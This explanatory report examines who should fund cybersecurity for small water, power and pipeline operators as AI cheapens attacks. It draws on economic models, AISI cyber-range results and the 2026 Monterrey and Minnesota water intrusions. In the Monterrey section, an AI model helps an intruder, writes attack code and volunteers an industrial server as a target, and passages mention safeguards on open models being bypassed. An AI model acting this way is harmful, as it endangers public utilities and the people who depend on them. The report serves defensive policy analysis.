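# Who pays to defend small water, power and pipeline operators as AI makes attacks cheaper

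## Why small operators spend too little on security, and what cheaper attacks change

Many Americans get their water, electricity or natural gas from very small organisations, such as a town water department, a power cooperative owned by its customers, or a company with a short stretch of pipeline. For security purposes, a small operator is one with few or no security staff. These operators run their pumps, valves and breakers with operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment rather than the office computers used for billing and email. One common type is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that might start a pump when the level in a tank drops. Operators increasingly put this equipment online so that one employee can watch several sites from home, but this also gives intruders a way in.

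An attack on a small water, power or pipeline operator can leave a town without water or power, and most of the cost falls on people other than the operator. Attacks are also getting cheaper as AI takes over work that used to need skilled people. Who should pay for the defence is a question of economics as much as engineering, and economists had most of the tools to study it well before AI became a factor.

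### How many operators there are, and how small

The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), a briefing for Congress, counts nearly 49,500 community water systems, legally defined as those that supply the same residents all year. The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates them, classes 81% as small, meaning they serve 3,300 people or fewer. These roughly 40,000 small systems supply only 7% of the people on community water, about 24 million people, or an average of 600 per system. The largest systems, fewer than a tenth of the total, supply 84% of customers.

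Electricity follows a similar pattern, though a somewhat less extreme one. The American Public Power Association (APPA) represents utilities owned by towns and other public bodies. Its *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* lists 1,998 of these, along with 859 cooperatives and 174 investor-owned companies. The investor-owned companies have 66.2% of customers, public utilities 15.0% and cooperatives 13.2%. The average investor-owned company therefore has about 646,000 customers, the average cooperative 26,000 and the average public utility under 13,000. Los Angeles raises the public average, and 1,238 of the public utilities have between 11 and 4,000 customers.

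Small gas and pipeline operators are harder to count. Some towns also run a gas utility, and small companies own pipelines, but there seems to be no standard count of these operators by size, as there is for water and power.

Small operators pay more per customer for security because much of the cost is fixed. A town of 600 and a city of 600,000 both need someone to read alerts and install software updates, a barrier between the office network and the systems that control the plant, backups, a rehearsed plan for running the plant by hand, and a firm to call when something goes wrong. If the whole package cost $100,000 a year, to use an illustrative figure, the city would pay 17 cents per resident and the town $167. New York State has had to estimate costs of this kind for its own water rules. A real town would need less equipment than a real city, but far more than a thousandth as much. The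 Congressional Research Service also cites economies of scale to explain why large systems find it easier to update technology and hire specialists.

The money has to come out of rates, which a city council or elected board usually sets. APPA describes its members as community-owned and locally governed, and that local control is part of public power's appeal but also makes security harder to fund. Devon Regal writes in *Cybersecurity on Tap*, for the Aspen Institute, that utilities depend on "local political will to raise rates". As a result they are chronically underfunded, most of all in poor places. Regal borrows the security expert Wendy Nather's phrase "cyber poverty line" for the level of knowledge and resources that many water utilities fall well below. A board member who votes for a security budget adds a visible charge to every bill and, if the spending works, has no visible result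 to point to.

Security competes with other costs for the revenue from customers' rates. S&P (2026), the credit-rating agency, revised more of its outlooks for not-for-profit utilities to negative in 2025 than to stable or positive, partly because utilities were slow to recover rising costs from customers. Utilities are also losing staff, and the head of the National Rural Water Association reported that 52% of full-time water operators in a survey planned to retire within ten years. Federal law requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write emergency plans. Both are voluntary for smaller systems, on the reasoning that a disruption at a larger system does more damage to public health.

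### Who bears the harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. If an attack stops a town's water plant for a week, the utility loses a week's sales and pays for repairs and overtime. Households buy bottled water, and restaurants and schools close. The hospital trucks water in or sends patients elsewhere, the sewage works and any power plant that cools with town water are disrupted too, and the state sends emergency crews. Almost none of these costs to others appear in the utility's accounts. Benjamin Murphy and Stone (2025) observe in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a company that suffers a breach is rarely liable for the costs to consumers and society, and so can rationally ignore them.

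The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) provides figures for estimating this harm. For disaster grant decisions, the agency values a day without drinking water at $138 per person, a day without electricity at $199 and a day without wastewater service at $66, in 2022 dollars. The water figure includes both lost business activity and the cost to households. At that rate, a week without water would cost a town of 3,300 people about $3.2 million. An outage that long would be worse than usual, since many plants can fall back on manual operation. But the estimate leaves out illness and fires that crews could not fight without water pressure.

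Not all of the harm from an attack on a town-owned water system is external, because the residents who would go without water also elect the board. If they understood the risk and still voted for low rates, they would be risking a week of their own water, and outsiders would have little reason to object. A town-owned utility therefore underspends on security for several reasons. Harm to the hospital's out-of-town patients, a military base or the state budget is an externality. Harm to the voters themselves goes uncounted because they cannot see the risk or cannot afford to reduce it. A payer who fixes one of these problems may do little about the others.

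### Weakest links and free riders

One operator's security effort can also change how much everyone else's effort helps. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out how voluntary contributions to a shared good depend on the way they combine. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied this analysis to computer systems. In the weakest-link case, only the lowest effort matters, as with a city wall that is no better than its lowest point. In other cases, what matters is the sum of everyone's effort or only the single best effort.

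In Varian's model, each participant gains a value v if the system keeps working and pays a cost c for each unit of effort. Acting alone, each adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, so those with a higher ratio of v to c do more. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least protected member, so the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for all. Suppose two operators have the same costs, but one has a ratio of nine and the other a ratio of one. Both settle at the effort that a ratio of one justifies, while the best effort for the pair is what a ratio of five justifies, which is their combined value divided by their combined cost. The operator with the higher ratio would come out ahead by paying part of the other's bill, and that is the economic case for subsidising the weakest. The shortfall arises because the ratios differ. When all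 participants are identical, Varian finds no shortfall in the best equilibrium, however many there are.

Free riding occurs when security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In Varian's model of this case, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others do none. Warnings about new attacks are somewhat similar. A utility whose analyst spots and reports an intrusion helps every other utility, so each can wait for another to hire the analyst. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described a related problem in 2003, using airline baggage as an example. An airline that screens its own bags still loads unscreened bags from connecting airlines, so it has less reason to pay for screening as more airlines decline to.

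The weakest-link argument fits power utilities fairly well, because local distribution networks connect to a shared transmission grid. Water systems generally do not connect to one another, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so a disruption stays in one community and the argument fails on physical grounds. It still applies when a hostile government wants to frighten a whole country, because the attacker only needs to cut off one town's water and can choose the worst-defended town.

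A criminal who attacks for money, by contrast, needs the attacks to be profitable. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley used this to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, which is hard to explain if security depends on the weakest link. They argued that someone who attacks in bulk has to make a profit on average over all the targets, and so faces the sum of the defenders' efforts. A trick that would open a few bank accounts is unprofitable if trying it on a million people costs more than the successes bring in.

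### Why attackers passed small targets by

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had set out the underlying economics a year earlier in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. He divided attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it hits. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on his 2010 talk, gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim and so reaches far fewer people. To make up for that, the attacker has to choose victims worth much more than average and be able to identify them. Most potential victims aren't valuable enough, so most of them never face a targeted attack, even when they neglect basic precautions.

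Herley was writing about individual internet users, but his argument also applies to a village water plant. No mass-produced attack quite fits the plant's odd mixture of old equipment, and it has too little cash for anyone to put three weeks of skilled labour into attacking it. So the village came to no harm from its weak passwords, and for a long time spending almost nothing on security was not obviously a stupid choice.

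*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Nicholas Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that shows how AI changes the economics of an attack. The attacker's profit is the earnings per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting a weakness. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 300 small plants share a piece of software and an attacker expects $500 from each, or $150,000 in all. If finding and exploiting a weakness takes $200,000 of expert time, the attack loses money. If AI cuts that to $20,000, the attack makes $130,000, even though nothing about the plants has changed. The paper adds that attackers used to have to choose between attacking many targets crudely and a few carefully, and that language models may let them do both. It limits this argument to criminals seeking money, on the ground that governments already had the resources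 they needed.

Murphy and Stone apply the same logic to what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In their account, AI can carry out steps of an attack that used to need a person, people with little skill can attempt attacks, and investigators can no longer rely on human habits to identify culprits, so fear of arrest deters attackers less. They doubt that fear of a government's response will keep attackers away from utilities as the number of attackers grows, and they note that attackers misjudge the damage anyway. The criminals behind the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel pipeline, said afterwards that they had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

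This argument is mostly reasoning from incentives, as are later papers that reach the same conclusion. One of them, *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), expects AI agents to make tailored attacks worthwhile against mid-sized firms that once seemed too small for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has so far mainly sped up or multiplied existing kinds of attack, and it leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025) repeats federal findings of water systems that had never changed default passwords or that used one login for the whole staff. Existing methods, used faster and against more targets, are enough to breach such systems, and one intruder has already used AI to get into a Mexican water utility.

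### How much is enough: the Gordon–Loeb model

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland asked how much an organisation should spend on protecting information. Their answer balances two costs, the expected loss from a breach and the security spending itself. In one simple version, an operator that spends z dollars a year has total expected costs of

pL/(az + 1) + z

Here p is the yearly chance of a successful attack if the operator spends nothing, L is the loss from that attack, and a measures how much protection a dollar buys. If a is 0.0001, then $10,000 halves the chance of a breach, $20,000 cuts it to a third and $50,000 to a sixth, so each further dollar does less than the one before. Costs are lowest where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives (az + 1)² = apL, and so

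z = (√(apL) − 1)/a

When apL is 1 or less, the best amount to spend is nothing. If a is 0.0001 and p is 10%, for example, an operator that stands to lose less than $100,000 does best, counting only its own losses, to spend nothing. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) has the same square root and cut-off in its model of firms that deploy AI.

Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two broad families of breach curves, an organisation should never spend more than 1/e, about 37%, of its expected loss. For the simple curve above, the ceiling is 25%. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, reviews later work by others that extended the 37% ceiling to many more curves and found some for which it fails.

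The original model counted only the organisation's own loss. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Zhou added everyone else's losses, which puts a larger L into the same formula and changes the answer a good deal. In an illustrative case, a is 0.0001, p is 10%, and a successful attack costs the utility $400,000 and costs everyone, including the utility, $3.6 million. The $3.2 million difference is what a week without water costs a town of 3,300 at FEMA's rate. The table gives the spending that is best for the utility and the spending that is best for everyone.

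| Illustrative case | Best for the utility | Best for everyone | Gap | Yearly chance of a breach at the utility's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: p = 10%, a = 0.0001 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | 5% |
| AI makes attacks likelier: p = 40% | $30,000 | $110,000 | $80,000 | 10% |
| AI also makes defence more productive: p = 40%, a = 0.0002 | about $23,000 | about $80,000 | about $57,000 | about 7% |

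Before AI, spending $50,000 on security is best for society as a whole. With no security, the utility's own expected loss is 10% of $400,000, or $40,000. A utility that considers only its own finances would not spend $50,000 to avoid that loss, even if it fully understood the risk, so better information alone cannot raise its spending to that level.

When AI raises p to 40%, the utility sensibly triples its spending, but its chance of a breach still doubles. The gap also doubles, because it is proportional to the square root of p/a and attacks have become four times as likely. Making defensive spending twice as productive reverses only part of that increase. To return the gap to $40,000, AI would have to make defensive spending four times as productive, matching the rise in attacks.

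Small operators may not see even the twofold improvement. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes under-resourced bodies with old systems that face AI-assisted attackers but cannot adopt AI defences. It cites the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who expects organisations that have neglected the basics to be the first that AI exposes. The International AI Safety Report adds that defenders in critical sectors, unlike attackers, hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality.

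### What the model leaves out

The formula's largest omission is the budget, because it assumes that an operator can spend whatever is worth spending. Spending $30,000 or $110,000 a year comes to about $9 or $33 for each of 3,300 residents, and it has to compete with new pipes for votes. In a village of 600 with the same fixed costs, the amount per resident would be several times higher. Suppose the utility in the example cannot spend more than $10,000 a year. When p rises to 40%, its yearly chance of a breach rises to 20%, and the expected loss to everyone reaches $720,000 a year, compared with $360,000 if the utility could afford even the amount that best serves its own interests. An operator in this position would spend more if it had the money, so arguments about its incentives don't apply.

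The smooth curve also understates the problem, because nobody can hire a tenth of a security specialist and the first few thousand dollars may buy very little. Suppose the smallest useful package costs $40,000. Before AI, the utility has an expected loss of $40,000 without the package. With it, the utility spends $40,000 and still has an expected loss of $8,000, so it buys nothing, even though the package would save everyone together about $248,000 a year. Fixed costs can turn a modest underspend into no spending at all, which may be closer to the situation in a village water department. At a 40% risk the package does pay for itself, but the board has to believe that estimate, and Murphy and Stone note that organisations tend to raise their security budgets only after an attack.

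The model also assumes that attackers do not react. Varian sketches a contest in which they do, and the outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender does, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If the attacker does, the attacks continue and the defender has to make its maximum effort. Cheaper attacks can therefore change the outcome, and so can counting everyone's losses instead of only the utility's. In the example, everyone's combined stake is nine times the utility's, and a defence too expensive for the utility alone could still send the attacker elsewhere if others helped pay for it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) likewise finds conditions under which the best policy is to buy enough defence to deter the attack entirely. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026),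 by contrast, more AI-based defence raises the attacker's return on investing in AI, because it gives the attacker's AI more to wear down.

An attacker deterred by one utility may attack the next town's instead. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to cover attacks that defence merely diverts and defences that several parties share. Where diversion is common, one utility's spending is worth less to society than the table implies, and spending that covers all the utilities at once is worth more. Nobody knows the value of *a* for a real water plant, so the model can show the direction and rough proportion of changes but can't reliably give a board a dollar figure.

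### Who could pay

Ratepayers pay for security by default, and they also pay when a government imposes a mandate, a legal duty to meet a security requirement, without funding it. Mandates have some support in theory. Varian shows that where security depends on the weakest link, making parties pay for the damage they cause will not in general produce the right effort, whereas a legal standard of due care can. But a standard does not help an operator that cannot afford to meet it. For the smallest operators, outside money may be the only way to close the capability gap, the difference between the security they have and a stated minimum.

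State taxpayers bear part of the cost of an outage, through emergency crews and lost economic activity, so they would recover some of what they spent on security. National taxpayers have a stronger reason to pay when the attacker is a foreign government. A national programme can also build one service and spread its fixed cost over tens of thousands of operators. Insurers cover some of the loss in return for a premium, which gives them a reason to demand better security, but ratepayers still fund the premium. Suppliers of controllers and remote-access software can fix a weakness once for every plant that uses the product, which no single plant can do.

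AI developers are the newest candidates to pay for defense. Their products account for some of the rise from 10% to 40% in the example, and they have tools and money to offer defenders. But to charge them in proportion, someone would have to work out how much of the rise in attacks came from AI, and then how much came from each developer's products.

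## The AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility

In January 2026 an intruder got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area in northern Mexico, then tried and failed to get from there into the systems that control the plant. The intruder used two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, for much of the technical work.

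The utility was one victim of a larger campaign. In late February, researchers at the security firm Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from break-ins at Mexican government bodies. They asked Dragos, an American industrial security company, to study the part that concerned water. Dragos published its own account in *AI in the Breach*. A companion page, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, reports that the victims also included 11 government organisations.

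### What the AI made cheaper

Once inside, the intruder told Claude to explore the office network. Claude found a server that passed data between the office systems and the plant's controls. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the intruder had not asked it to look for industrial systems. Claude worked out what the server was for, rated it a valuable target and recommended attacking it. Two rounds of automated password guessing failed. The intruder then turned to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the control systems.

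AI saved the intruder time and labour. Claude picked out the server within hours of the break-in, and Dragos judges that a person mapping the network by hand would have needed considerably longer. Claude also wrote the intruder's main program, 17,000 lines in 49 modules, and fixed it whenever the intruder reported a failure. Dragos estimates that this cut days or weeks of work to hours. The GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish.

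The saving in skill matters more for small operators. The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment, and in Dragos's words, "The AI provided it." Many more criminals can break into an office network than can make sense of a water plant. Until now, a criminal who broke into a utility's billing system would often not have known that the pumps were within reach, and this ignorance protected utilities at no cost to them. Herley assumed that picking out a worthwhile victim took effort when arguing that most people never face a targeted attack. In Monterrey, the intruder did this with almost no effort.

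### What the evidence can support

Dragos examined more than 350 artifacts, mostly malicious scripts that the AI had written. They are good evidence of what the intruder had the AI build and how the AI reacted when something failed, but much weaker evidence about the intruder. Dragos could not identify the intruder or find any overlap with a known group. It also inferred its finding about the intruder's industrial knowledge from a lack of evidence, and an intruder who understood water plants but left the planning to Claude might have produced much the same files. One trade report gives a different date and attacker, but Dragos's account is preferable because Dragos worked from the recovered material.

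The "days or weeks" figure is an estimate by experienced analysts, since nobody ran the same break-in without AI. One case also can't show how common such intrusions are. Investigators study the intruders whose files they recover, so more careful ones may never appear in a report.

Dragos found that the techniques were all publicly documented and that the AI added no new ability to attack industrial equipment. The AI made known methods faster to use against familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords. Dragos also writes that it has not seen AI carry out attacks on industrial systems by itself. WaterISAC, which passes threat warnings among water utilities, gives the same assessment in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes a stronger claim from the head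 of Red Sift, another security company, who thinks AI is lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". That is hard to reconcile with this intrusion, in which the attacker was already inside the network and had two capable AI systems but still could not get past one login page.

Dragos sells a monitoring platform for industrial networks and advertises it on the page that offers its report. One of the report's main conclusions is that prevention alone will become less and less effective and that operators also need monitoring. That may be right, but Monterrey is an odd example to support it, because as far as anyone can tell, a preventive measure kept the intruder out of the controls. Monitoring might have caught the break-in earlier, but the files don't show whether it would have.

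The utility is also a large operator, serving about five million people, roughly a fifth as many as all of America's small community water systems combined. The failed login attempts there included factory-default passwords, which the Congressional Research Service has reported some American water systems never changed. The same attempt could well have succeeded at one of those systems.

### How capable the models are now

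The Monterrey intruder used models available at the turn of the year, and models have improved a great deal since. The most useful public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes another range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

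In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company range. It failed the industrial one, but AISI pointed out that it had got stuck on the office-network part, so the result was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model soon finished the company range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. Both ranges are easy in that the model starts inside the network and nobody defends it. Many small utilities have no one defending their networks either, so this simplification matters less for them than for a bank.

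AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The estimate is shaky for the longest tasks, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

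AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, of a company with sensitive research to protect. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

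AISI obtained those figures after switching off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its machines but no staff or AI watching for intruders, and some standard Windows defences were off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results. Zero Energy contains no pumps or valves, so the three successes in ten on the industrial range remain AISI's closest evidence about a water plant.

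The developers' own assessments also show AI models getting better at cyber tasks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document released with the model, rates it "Critical" for cyber risk, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security firm Irregular carried out with OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as stronger overall at cyber tasks than anything it had released before.

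Anthropic reported in an earlier system card that it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and it attributed the model's skill at them to general improvement. This bears on who is responsible for AI-assisted attacks because, if Anthropic is right, a developer can't avoid producing a model capable of them just by leaving hacking out of the training.

In the hypothetical example of 300 plants, an attacker expected $500 from each. Even one day of an expert's time would cost at least that much, while $168 of computing would leave most of the money. The comparison overstates the attacker's prospects, because the attacker would still have to find a way in, get paid and avoid arrest, and would need a model without working safeguards.

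### How long before anyone can use them

A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and ban users, but it can't do that with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is so roughly the time defenders have before an ability reaches people no company can cut off.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber ability of a closed model released four months earlier. On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models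 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that the newer GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests on different models, so Epoch AI's longer estimate does not mean that the gap has widened. Epoch AI's estimate for cyber is also longer than the four-month lag in general ability that its *Open-weight models* lists for the first months of 2026.

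The open models also cost less to run in attempts on AISI's simulated networks, as the table shows. The first three rows are AISI's estimates at the developers' list prices, and the other two are the median costs Zorz reported.

| Model | Type | Network attacked | How far it got | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | closed | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | part of the way | about $85 |
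| GLM-5.2 | open | The Last Ones | about as far as Opus 4.5 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | The Last Ones | less far | about $1.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | Zero Energy (hardened) | all the way | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | Zero Energy | all the way | $168 |

At $1.19 a try, an attacker with a long list of badly protected targets can afford many failures, even though an attempt that stalls halfway isn't worth much to a criminal.

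Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they compared it with. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in the contrast. Its own safeguards had also failed to keep the Monterrey intruder from using Claude a few months before, so attacks at that level were already possible without waiting for open models to catch up.

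If the lag holds at six or seven months, open models will have something like GPT-6 Astra's abilities around the middle of 2027. AISI does not claim to know whether the lag will hold. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, inferred that the agencies believe governments can no longer keep such abilities out of malicious hands. A town that sets its water budget once a year may vote on security spending only once before mid-2027.

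### New flaws and old weaknesses

Most of the alarming results of 2026 concern software flaws that attackers could not previously find or exploit. The cost of finding and exploiting them has fallen steeply. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from a fix to the flaw and built a working attack for about $1,000 of computing. It did so for six releases of the browser.

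Some towns have a pump controller that accepts commands from anyone on the internet, with no password or the factory one. An attacker doesn't need to discover a flaw to operate it, so making flaws easier to find changes nothing there. The work of finding the controller, learning what it did and writing software to operate it used to protect it, and AI has reduced that work. In August 2026, a month after attacks on American water systems, five federal agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) that attackers are using AI to write attack scripts for industrial controllers from public information. The weaknesses involved are already known, but the agencies write that this use of AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", and they list water among the most targeted sectors.

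For such a town, the cheaper use of old weaknesses matters far more at present. It is also easier to fix, since the agencies' main advice is to list the controllers, update them, take them off the internet and tighten access. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave organisations in general similar advice after the Zero Energy result, telling them to expose less to the internet.

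Cheaper discovery of flaws will still affect small operators, but more slowly. When a supplier fixes a flaw in a controller, attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw. Firefox users get updates soon after a fix is published, but a water department may take years to install one. If turning a controller fix into an attack also costs $1,000 and 300 plants use the product, the attacker pays a little over $3 per plant and has years to attack them. A burst of fixes is therefore good for everyone who installs them promptly, but could leave the slowest operators worse off.

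### Cheaper defence, for those who can use it

The same abilities help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders given early access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. AISI tried something similar on its own research platform, where one model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. That search cost less than £150, and the whole project cost under £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. In the past, they would have had to hire specialists to look for it, with no guarantee of a result.

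So a defender can now search a network for roughly what an attacker pays to break into one. The defender must then repair what the search found, whereas the attacker is nearly finished after breaking in. AISI has engineers who could follow the five steps and close them off. In a water department with two operators, someone would have to understand the finding, arrange for a contractor and perhaps take a pump out of service during the repair. The five agencies advise owners to test every controller update in a separate development environment before installing it. The advice is sound, but a village has no means of following it.

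A town can often fix its most dangerous weaknesses without AI, if somebody knows about them. The agencies warn that owners may not know, particularly where an outside contractor has remote access to the controllers.

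## The July 2026 attacks on American water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, intruders tampered with the equipment that towns across Minnesota use to run their wells, water towers and sewage pumps. Within days, utilities in other states reported the same trouble. The damage was slight, and the towns that have spoken publicly had their equipment working again within hours or a few days. But dozens of operators were compromised almost at once, apparently by one simple method, and the towns, the state and the federal government had to divide the work of recovery.

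### What the intruders did

A town's wells, water towers and lift stations (pumps that raise sewage so it can flow to the treatment works) may be miles apart. A cheap way to monitor them all is to fit each site's PLC with a cellular modem, so that a computer at the works can reach it over the mobile network. If the modem accepts connections from anywhere, strangers can reach the PLC too. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found this was a common way in during July.

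The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a warning issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 30 July, describes what the intruders did next. They changed the controller's IP address, the number other computers use to find it, so the town's central system lost contact with it. They also turned on password protection with a password of their own, which kept staff from simply changing the address back. The FBI had seen this only on one family of controllers, Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400.

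Attacks on controllers that only took readings left staff unable to monitor towers or pumps that kept working, while attacks on controllers that ran equipment could stop a pump. Utilities reported flooding and lost pressure to the FBI. Lost pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can then seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found that someone had altered the programs on its controllers at several sites. That is more worrying than a changed password, which staff notice as soon as they try to log in.

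Minnesota has not named the controllers involved in its attacks, so the link between those attacks and the FBI's description is likely but unconfirmed. The state's technology agency, Minnesota IT Services, told The Hacker News that intruders had used similar methods to get into the state's systems, and that the pattern matched what federal agencies were seeing elsewhere.

### Seven, nine, twelve or a hundred

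The published totals of seven and twelve are counts of states, while nine is the number of water systems in Michigan that reported attacks (Casey, 2026, *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting hackers targeted*, Associated Press). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI by 30 July, and on 4 August ABC News gave the higher figure in *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026).

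| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | more than 30 | water systems in Minnesota | Minnesota IT Services |
| 30 July | at least 7 | states with incidents since 27 July | FBI and EPA |
| 1 August | 9 | water systems in Michigan | Michigan officials |
| 4 August | at least 12 | states with possible intrusions | unnamed sources, to ABC News |
| late August | more than 100 | internet-exposed systems in the water sector, for the whole of July | CISA |

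The rise from seven states to twelve may reflect late confirmation rather than spreading attacks. Columbus Water Works in Georgia was breached on 27 July but confirmed it only on 5 August, according to the running log in Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026). CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) gave the same total as ABC, also from unnamed sources. Twelve is the best figure for the number of states, but nobody has published the full list, and by 10 August only five had been publicly identified: Minnesota, Michigan, Georgia, South Dakota and New Jersey.

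CISA's figure of more than 100 systems was the first federal attempt to estimate the scale of the attacks. It covers all of July, including the weeks before the Minnesota attacks. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) took "systems" to mean utilities, but the word could also mean pieces of equipment, in which case a single city might account for a dozen or more. Abdullahi's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) points out that the count does not show that one attacker was behind every incident.

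Minnesota's count of 30 systems includes any system where investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the water stopped, according to Stengle and Tucker (2026) in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*. Four places came forward: Braham, Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain. The state classes the others as "nonpublic" (WNOV, 2026), so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether those four were hit hardest or were just the most willing to disclose an attack.

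The attackers do not seem to have chosen victims by size. The largest known disruption was at the Clayton County Water Authority, outside Atlanta, where pressure dropped and the authority advised its 300,000 customers to boil their water. It restored service within hours. CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that the attackers were targeting water organisations of all sizes.

### Braham and Plymouth

Braham has about 1,700 residents and a two-person public works department. On the Monday morning, an operator noticed that the water tower needed filling and the well was not pumping. At about 9:30 the city announced that its treatment plant was offline "for an unknown reason", according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). Mayor Nate George later told MPR News that the plant had power but no controls.

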